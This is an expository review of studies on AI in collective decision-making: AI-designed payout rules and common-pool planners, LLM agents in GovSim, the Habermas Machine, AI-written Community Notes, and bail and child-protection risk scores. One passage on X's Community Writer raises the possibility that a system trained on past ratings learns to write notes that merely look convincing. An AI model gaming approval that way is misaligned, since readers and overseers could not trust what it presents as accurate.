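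This is augmentation but not evidence of synergy, because a program that can see the whole network could colour 20 points almost immediately. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (2021) reports that randomness also helps when every player is a program. The colouring game is a useful model of problems in which nobody has a complete view and nobody loses by helping, but in many other collective problems the person who makes the first concession ends up worse off.

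### Dividing the proceeds of cooperation

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used AI to design a rule for such a problem. In their game, four players each receive some coins every round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players.

Suppose one player has ten coins and contributes five, while three others each have two coins and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three established principles of fairness would divide it as follows.

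| Principle | Basis for payment | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With equal shares, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4 coins, so contributions tend to fall over time. The liberal egalitarian principle rewards poorer players for effort, but in this example the richer player contributes five coins and gets back only half of them. In the experiments, richer players contributed less under this principle when the others were poorer.

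Koster and colleagues developed their own rule in four steps:

1. They trained neural networks on about 4,000 records of people playing the game. The networks learned to predict how much a player would contribute next, so they could serve as virtual players.
2. They gave the virtual players a way to vote. People had mostly preferred the rule that paid them more relative to the coins they started with, so the virtual players voted on the same basis.
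3. They let another network divide the fund in many simulated games. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to increase a reward, changed its divisions to win more votes.
4. They tested the resulting rule on new groups of people, used the data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the votes, so players had no reason to vote against their real preference. The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. When the coins were most unequally divided, the AI's rule had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian one.

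The AI's rule also rewarded players mainly for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. A version trained on virtual players who maximised their own earnings was less popular. It paid mostly the poorer players, so the richer player stopped contributing and the whole group earned less.

Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to do the AI's task, and paid them £2 for every vote their divisions won. When 244 new players experienced both, 62.4 per cent preferred the AI's rule to the people's divisions. No condition let a person and the AI design a rule together, so the study can't show whether they would have outperformed either alone. The liberal egalitarian rule, which the AI's rule beat by a small margin, was also a more demanding comparison than people with an hour's training.

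Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review similar uses of AI in designing auctions and tax policy.

### Keeping a common pool alive

The fund in that game started afresh every round, whereas the stock in a fishery depends on how much people left before. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a pool that could run out. The pool started at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, a planner divided units among four players, who kept some and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, so if the planner gave out a full pool, players had to return about 71 per cent of it to refill it.

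One simple planner gave everyone equal amounts, which let players keep everything and rely on what others returned. Another gave out units in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round. A player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and were permanently excluded. A third planner mixed the two policies equally.

The AI planner learned from virtual players, as in the earlier study, but its goal was to maximise the group's total earnings instead of votes. Forty groups of people played under each planner.

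| Planner | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI | 65% | About 36% |

Players earned about 150 per cent more under the AI planner than under the proportional one, and their earnings were more equal. When players failed to contribute, the AI planner gave them nothing, usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer that let them take part again. It also shared resources more equally when the pool was fuller.

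Koster and colleagues turned this last pattern into a formula. It gives equal shares a weight of (R/200)²², where R is the number of units in the pool, and gives proportional shares the remaining weight. Equal shares have all the weight when the pool is full, at 200 units, but only about a third when it is 95 per cent full and a tenth when it is 90 per cent full. The pool therefore has to recover almost completely before everyone receives a substantial share.

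In a new test, the formula earned players about as much as the AI planner and left them more equal. A retrained AI planner later earned players slightly more than the formula, again with more inequality. Players preferred the formula and judged it fairer and easier to understand. But players under the formula had read how it worked, while those under the AI planner had learned only its goal, so some of this preference may have come from the instructions.

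The AI planner was a better rule than the simple planners, but it did not make decisions together with the players. The formula is closer to a human–AI combination because the researchers derived it from the AI's behaviour. Whether it counts as synergy depends on how much equality and approval matter relative to total earnings.

### Changing who interacts with whom

An AI system can also affect cooperation without controlling anyone's income. In McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues' (2023) *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, 16 players formed a network and chose each round whether to cooperate. Cooperating cost a player $0.05 per neighbour in game capital and gave each neighbour $0.10. An AI planner then recommended that particular players form or break links, and the players could refuse.

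Groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5 per cent. The table shows the rate in the fifteenth and last round, with 11 to 13 groups in each condition.

| Planner | Final cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| None (fixed links) | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| Rule that separates cooperators from defectors | 61.2% |
| AI planner | 77.7% |

The AI planner linked cooperators to one another and broke links between defectors, the players who did not cooperate. It left each defector with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. Early in the game it often linked cooperators to defectors, and later it broke more of these links. Defectors earned no less than cooperators, so financial punishment cannot explain why cooperation rose.

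McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the strategy. The probability that it recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector rose from 4.8 per cent in the first round to 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule worked about as well as the AI planner. Rules that added many links without regard to players' behaviour failed, so a dense network alone was not enough.

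Groups with the AI planner did better than groups with fixed links, which counts as augmentation. A comparison with AI alone is impossible, because only the players can cooperate. The experiment also had no groups whose members were free to choose their own partners without a planner, so it does not show whether the AI improved on letting people choose for themselves.

The effect of the separating rule depends heavily on the details. McKee and colleagues based the rule on *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), in which cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent in the groups whose links the bots helped to reshape. In McKee and colleagues' game, cooperation fell under their version of the rule. Changing links may also matter more than the shape of the network. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public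 Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compared five fixed networks of 24 people and found no significant difference in average contributions.

### Language models without people

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents manage a fishery, a pasture or a polluted river without human participants. Under the rules that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the shared pool holds up to 100 units, and each agent privately chooses how much to take. The remainder then doubles, up to the limit of 100. From a full pool, five agents can each take 10 units per round indefinitely, but if each takes 20, nothing is left after one round.

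Most of the LLMs tested in 2024 exhausted the shared resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54 per cent. *Cooperate or Collapse* attributes most failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Discussion between agents was critical to success, and agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that large models could sustain cooperation without this prompt.

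Better reasoning may not be enough, however. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so had no downside for them.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five LLM agents make rules for their fishery. They write each rule as a short program and vote on it. A rule can fine agents for excessive catches, transfer resources or remove a member. In one version, the fishery could not feed all five. The agents readily drafted rules to remove members but almost never passed them.

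These experiments are an incomplete AI-only baseline. They have no human players, and their rules differ from those of Koster and colleagues' game, so the survival rates are not comparable. The experiments also use older models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, runs GovSim with GPT-4.1, from 2025, and Llama 3.3, from 2024.

### From games to treaties

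Koster and colleagues' planners succeeded partly because they could withhold money from players who did not contribute. Governments cannot withhold a stable climate from a country that keeps polluting, so that country still benefits when others cut emissions, much as every player received an equal share in the game where contributions declined. Governments can threaten to withhold something else, such as trade or aid, but they must first agree to do so and accept the consequences.

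Players in the games also have little of the power that countries use to shape international agreements. The richest player had up to five times as many coins as the others, but each player had one vote, and the richest could resist only by contributing less. Contributing less was enough to defeat the rule that favoured the poorer majority. A powerful country can also leave an agreement, threaten its neighbours or refuse to let others set the rules. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that GovSim gives every agent the same rights, and introduces a version in which one agent may seize the entire pool. But the agents are LLMs, so the study can't establish how people or governments would respond.

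Arms control adds the problems of secrecy and catastrophic loss. After every round, players in the games learn exactly what the others did, while inspectors may have to infer a weapons programme from incomplete evidence. McKee and colleagues' planner kept defectors in contact with cooperators, who lost a few cents when a neighbour took advantage of them, but a state that disarms while its neighbour secretly rearms could lose a war.

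The training method would also be hard to transfer to climate and arms treaties. Virtual players predicted well because they had learned from thousands of games with the same known payoffs, played by people from similar online pools. There are far fewer treaties to learn from, their terms differ, and governments disagree about what a given outcome would be worth to them.

Half an hour is also a short time for judging an institution. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) found that a low default for how much people took from a shared resource reduced their use of it only temporarily. Koster and colleagues' results were more encouraging, because earnings under their AI planner grew over three successive games, but all three games took place in one session.

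People may also respond differently when they know that AI is involved. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) report in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people often cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. In one experiment they describe, bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate until the researchers told those partners they were dealing with bots. Li and colleagues did not disclose Gemini's involvement, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred human referees if they had known who was deciding. Governments negotiating a treaty would expect to be told whether AI was involved.

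The results are more likely to apply to institutions that already control what their members receive, such as a fisheries agency that allocates quotas or a fund that pays landowners to protect forests. They could test whether short exclusions followed by a generous second chance work better than permanent exclusions. They could also use a published formula, as Koster and colleagues did, so that members could check how they were treated.

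## Trials of AI in public deliberation and fact-checking

Researchers have also tested AI on public disagreements, where the main measure of success is whether people accept the result. The best-studied uses are drafting statements that people with opposing views can accept and writing corrections to misleading social media posts.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a human mediator who meets each party privately and then makes a proposal to all of them.

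A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group of about five writes a short paragraph giving their opinion, for example on lowering the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts 16 possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second, smaller LLM predicts how each member would rank the drafts, given what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects one draft. The rule prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.
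5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The members rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, which the members rank before choosing between the first winner and the best revision.

Tessler and colleagues trained both LLMs on the statements and rankings of earlier groups. Many of the same researchers discuss the system in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), where they say that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the members' approval.

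In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and were paid a bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the AI's. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time.

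This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the experiment included no professional mediators. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and longer statements got better ratings. But members still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

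A full test of synergy would include statements that a person and the AI wrote together. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the AI's drafts, but the 2024 experiments did not try this. To measure what members' criticism adds, the researchers asked everyone in 50 further groups to write criticisms and then rank statements written with and without them. The groups preferred the statements that used the criticisms, so people improved the result more than another attempt by the AI would have.

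### Changes in opinion

Tessler and colleagues also asked group members their position on each question before and after the session. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60 (80 − 20). Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

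Agreement stayed the same in 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. But opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so the cause may be private mediation in general. Participants reported no change in their own views in 60 per cent of rounds and a move towards the group in 30 per cent.

To check how the system treated minorities, the researchers converted every text into numbers representing its meaning and estimated each side's weight in the group statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. But members' opinions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in about 30 per cent of rounds, than towards the minority, which grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

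The last test was an online citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits such assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
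|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. The evidence is weaker for the last three shifts than for the first two. Every group in the assembly used the AI mediator, so the shifts may partly reflect spending a quarter of an hour thinking about a question. The researchers found no significant evidence that slanted statements had swayed opinions, but their estimate does not rule out a modest effect. The sessions also lacked the expert testimony and fact-finding of an ordinary citizens' assembly.

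### Objections to AI-mediated agreement

The Habermas Machine cannot check facts, so if five people share a false belief about crime, its statement may repeat that belief. Tessler and colleagues reply that other democratic procedures have the same weakness, and that the system should be one part of a longer process with balanced recruitment. The 2026 paper adds that an AI system could supply vetted information during the discussion. These are reasonable answers to ignorance, but they don't ensure justice, because well-informed people can still agree on a policy that harms someone outside the group.

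*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that "common ground" is broader than consensus. A group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, which gives them an agenda for a vote or a negotiation. The system can write such statements, but it selects the drafts that it predicts members will rank highest, so a clear account of a disagreement reaches the group only if the system predicts that members will rank it above a comfortable compromise.

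The members of a group also never speak to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post from the magazine Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than a meeting, but they say that people may be more honest when nobody is watching, and that an online process can include many who would never get a place at a meeting. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints. Whether a settlement lasts without personal trust is an open question, and trust probably matters more between two communities in conflict than among strangers who will never meet again.

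A fourth objection concerns who frames the issue. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Palomo Hernández's (2025) argument that the training data, the goal of the optimisation and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Members can vote only on statements the model has written, and the developers took no special steps to make the drafts represent the range of opinion. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and propose remedies such as changing the voting rule to give minorities more weight and letting members inspect and correct the system's predictions of their preferences. Members can already object to the framing in their criticisms. A human mediator also frames the issue, but thousands of groups using the same model might all receive a similar framing.

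These replies are mostly proposals, since the 2026 paper reports no new trial. It also raises problems that the original experiments could not test. The system relies on people stating their real views, but participants with something to gain might exaggerate to pull the statement towards them. It is also unclear whether the method works for large groups, because a statement that satisfies 1,000 people may have very little content. The researchers suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the results in two further stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, so they could more easily notice if the AI had invented an opinion.

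### How Community Notes selects corrections

Community Notes, on the social network X, has relied on agreement across political divisions since 2021. Volunteers write short notes with sources to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

A simple average would let the larger political camp decide. The algorithm instead fits a model to all the ratings at once. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

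rating = μ + u + n + v·s

Here μ is the overall average, u is the rater's general generosity, n is the note's helpfulness score, v is the rater's viewpoint, and s is the note's slant. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, and on X they correspond closely to left and right. The term v·s accounts for support that comes from one side only, so n is high only when raters on both sides find the note helpful.

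Suppose 80 raters lean left (v = −1) and 20 lean right (v = 1), and set μ and u to zero. Ninety per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right support Note A, while 70 per cent of each group support Note B. Note A has more supporters, 74 compared with 70, but Note B ranks higher because its score is 0.7 and Note A's is 0.5. Note A has a slant of −0.4, and Note B has none.

The algorithm also pulls n towards zero, and a note needs enough ratings to outweigh this. In practice, X shows a note only after it has about ten ratings. The supply of notes, the time people take to write them and the attention of raters therefore limit the system. Speed matters because a note cannot undo sharing that happened before it appeared.

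### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and LLMs write notes while only people rate them. It predicted that the combination would be better than either kind of writer alone. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Anyone can now build one, but it must pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. X then limits how many notes it may submit based on how raters judge its notes.

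For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months from November 2025. It searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether a correction was needed and wrote 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts.

X showed 18 per cent of people's notes as helpful, compared with 13 per cent of the AI's, but many of the human notes had more time to collect ratings. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, and where both kinds of note existed, two-thirds of the human ones came first. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes averaged 0.21 and people's 0.18, though the difference in how many would have been shown was not significant.

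Raters more often credited the AI's notes with good sources and less often called them biased. They also marked them "not needed" more often (37 per cent compared with 26), frequently because the AI had corrected a joke or opinion as if it were a factual claim. Li and Bakker estimate that the AI's notes led by about 10 points on a 100-point scale among neutral and left-leaning raters but by only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. They conclude that the AI's notes received better ratings across the political spectrum, although their main model implies that raters furthest to the right preferred human notes.

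By summer 2026, AI had become the main source of visible notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the Community Writer, a system that X's own Community Notes team operates. It predicts which posts will attract a helpful note, drafts several versions with two Grok models, discards weak drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. These were its shares of all activity from 2 to 29 June 2026:

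| Measure | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes shown as helpful | 52% |
| Views of helpful notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time. This reverses the order in Li and Bakker's trial. Some posts now reach AI writers within minutes, because the largest of X's lists includes posts with only slight signs that users doubt them. The software has to reject most of these posts.

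The case for synergy is that people and AI often covered different posts. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42 per cent had notes only from AI writers and 30 per cent had notes only from people. But Miller and colleagues also infer that people often saw a good AI note and decided not to write another. If so, people would have covered some of those posts themselves, and 42 per cent overstates what AI added. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86 per cent in the year after the first AI writer arrived, but this too is only suggestive, because a comparison over time cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes on the platform.

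All these figures measure approval rather than accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 per cent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study predates AI writers. The Community Writer learned from past ratings what raters find helpful, so it could learn to produce notes that merely look convincing. Human raters guard against this only if they check the sources. X's team evaluated its own product, but the notes, ratings and code are public.

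Closer collaboration has done less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then revises in response to people's ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May. Human feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when experienced contributors challenged the main claim. Yet X showed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone.

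This does not show that collaboration produces worse notes, because collaborative notes mostly dealt with posts that had attracted no other notes, and many received too few ratings. De and colleagues identify limited human participation as a key bottleneck. More drafts therefore help little unless more people are willing to rate them, which is why the Community Writer deletes its weak notes early.

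The growth of AI writing has also changed who supplies the corrections. In late 2025, a Tow Center analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, the news site Indicator reported that eight AI accounts were writing half of all notes. Human writing was already concentrated, since the top 1 per cent of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes in 2024, according to an earlier Indicator article. But those authors were independent of one another and of the platform, whereas a system run by X's team now writes most of the notes that X displays. Raters can still reject any of these notes, but they can approve only corrections that have been written.

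### Reading responses to a consultation

Governments that consult the public on a new law may receive tens of thousands of written comments. Consult, a tool from the UK government's Incubator for AI, reads the answers to each question, proposes a list of themes and assigns every answer to one or more of them. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures.

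They compared its assignments with those of human reviewers. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, which summarises the results, gives an F1 score of 0.76. This score combines precision, the share of the AI's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the right labels that the AI found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If reviewers and Consult each attach 100 labels, for example, a score of 0.76 means 76 match. The differences had a negligible effect on which themes were most common.

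The ranking of themes is a lenient test, because scattered errors mostly cancel out in large totals. In a consultation, one response from a nurse who has noticed a dangerous loophole may matter more than a thousand identical complaints, yet losing it would barely change the ranking. The score also needs a human benchmark, since two people who sort the same answers will disagree on some of them. The strictest benchmark comes from reviewers who have not seen the AI's labels and so cannot be influenced by them.

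Consult's developers intended officials to examine the themes on a dashboard and search the responses behind them, but for the largest consultations, the government planned to stop having officials review every response individually. That would save a great deal of work, but no person would read some citizens' responses unless officials checked a random sample and looked for unusual ones.

### Simulated citizens and legitimacy

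None of these systems runs on AI alone. The Habermas Machine needs people's opinions, criticisms and votes, Community Notes needs human raters, and Consult needs public responses. An AI-only version would have to replace the people whose views are the subject of the exercise.

The Habermas Machine already does this to a small extent when it predicts how members would rank its drafts. The members' own votes then show whether the chosen drafts suit them. Without those votes, a wrong prediction could go unnoticed. Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views.

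*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and delegates deliberation to AI representatives. It argues that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people's attention limits the size of the discussion because they still have to read, write and come back as it develops. A more extreme version would simulate citizens from demographic data without asking real people anything.

One way to test such a simulation is to compare its result with a real assembly's. It would have to predict how people change their minds as well as what they think at the start. For the UK assembly, it should have reproduced the 12-point shift on asylum and the lack of movement on Brexit.

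Even a perfect prediction of an assembly's decision would not amount to consent. If a simulated assembly recommended the same prison policy as a real one, no citizen would have had the chance to raise a new argument or refuse the terms. But people accept many decisions they had no part in, such as a central bank's interest rates. The bank has authority because elected politicians gave it a task and can change its mandate. A parliament could likewise commission a simulated assembly, publish the method and remain free to reject the advice. The result could then be legitimate as expert advice about public opinion, but not as a decision by the public.

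People may also object to AI in a process they take part in. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They had not seen what an AI mediator would write. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote group statements and still tended to prefer its work, but they had already agreed to take part and were paid for it. If sceptics refuse to join a public process, the group's statement may please all its members and still fail to represent the population.

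## Field evidence from courts, public agencies and clinics

Many courts, child-protection agencies and hospitals use predictive software but leave the final decision to a person. Field studies can show whether that person's involvement improves outcomes such as the number of defendants who miss court dates, children who end up in hospital and cancers that go unnoticed.

### The problem of unseen outcomes

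At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial and on what conditions. Many American judges first see a risk score, which a formula calculates from facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record. To compare the judge with the score, researchers need to know which defendants would miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. They can observe this only for defendants judges release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

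Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them misbehave, a misconduct rate of 15 per cent. A risk score would also have released 80 people. The judge released 70 of those, 8 of whom misbehaved, and detained the other ten, so there is no record of how those ten would have behaved if released. The score's misconduct rate would be 10 per cent if all ten had behaved well and 22.5 per cent if all ten had misbehaved. The records therefore cannot show whether the judge or the score chose better, and more records of the same kind would not help.

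### Bail judges who override the software

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The software recommended detaining the roughly 16 per cent of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest, but judges could overrule it for any reason. They released 54 per cent of the defendants it would have detained and detained 12 per cent of those it would have released.

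The court's rota assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant had been released. They repeated the procedure for defendants below each risk score to estimate the misconduct rate if the software had made the decisions, at any release rate.

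They then compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate, to avoid mistaking strictness for skill. A strict judge and a lenient one can be equally good at telling who is dangerous.

On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher under the judges than under the software. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than a random choice of whom to release, with a standard error of 14 points.

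These results depend heavily on the extended trend. If Angelova and colleagues had instead assumed the best and worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the software could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. A more cautious estimate, which extends the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and uses the best and worst cases beyond that, still puts the share at 87 per cent or more.

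The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference.

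Only a small minority of judges showed synergy with the AI, and a court could not easily use this because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. However, a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so a court with more data might eventually learn whose overrides to trust.

### A randomised trial of risk scores

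A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The researchers calculated a score and a recommendation for every case but showed them to the judge in only a randomly chosen half of cases. The judge could release a defendant on a signature, without payment, or require cash bail.

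Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. They counted it as an error if someone released on a signature then misbehaved, or if someone required to pay cash would have behaved well without it. The second kind of error cannot be observed, but randomisation still allows a comparison of the two groups.

Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and N people in each would behave well if released on a signature. N is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because cases were assigned to them at random.

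| | Released on a signature, behaved well | Released on a signature, misbehaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 600 | 150 | 150 + (N − 600) = N − 450 |
| Judge with the score | 610 | 140 | 140 + (N − 610) = N − 470 |

In this example the score prevents 20 errors, whatever N is. In the actual trial, the score did not change the judge's error rate. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still required cash in about a quarter of cases.

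No defendant's release was decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate a range for how the software would have performed without the judge. In the 943 cases where the judge had not seen the software's recommendation, the two disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge accepted a signature where the software recommended cash bail, so the records show how the defendant behaved after release. The researchers needed best- and worst-case assumptions only for the other 89, which kept the range fairly narrow. The software alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent offences. It tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. An LLM they tested in its place also did worse than the judge.

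The software beat most judges in one city but lost to the judge in Wisconsin, partly because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the software ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the software's recommendations as they stood, and it recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with the judge's 25 per cent. A system can rank defendants well and still set the threshold for cash bail in the wrong place. Grimon and Mills (2025) also point out in *Better Together?* that the Wisconsin trial evaluated a single judge, who may have been unusually good.

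A recommendation can also affect a judge's decision by changing the risk of disagreeing with it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that recommendations change what judges risk, since a judge who releases someone on the software's advice may expect less blame if that person reoffends.

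Public pressure can lead judges to follow algorithmic advice more closely. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the advice more closely did not mean the judges used it any better.

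### Child protection

American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect and can't investigate them all. Grimon and Mills tested a risk score in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which families to visit. Over 17 months, 4,681 children entered the trial. For a randomly chosen half of the households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted the child's chance of entering foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency.

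The score did not reflect the new allegation. A child with no record could score low even when a caller reported sexual abuse, which the law required the agency to investigate. A child could also score high because of a family's long record when the new report described nothing that counted as abuse. The workers therefore always had information that the software lacked, and they knew from their training what the score left out.

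Grimon and Mills measured harm by hospital records from across the state, which are independent of the agency's own judgement.

| Outcome | Effect of access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of harm | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent and trauma admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | −60% | 0.004 |

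This is augmentation that benefits children, but the evidence is moderate. The main result is only just significant, and Grimon and Mills had not planned the analysis of the worst 1 per cent in advance. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the fall in injury admissions at 29 per cent.

The teams investigated about as many families as before, and they did not visit high-scoring children more often. They chose differently among children with similar scores. With the score, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it. The teams also mentioned changes in a family's circumstances more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those in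 which the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

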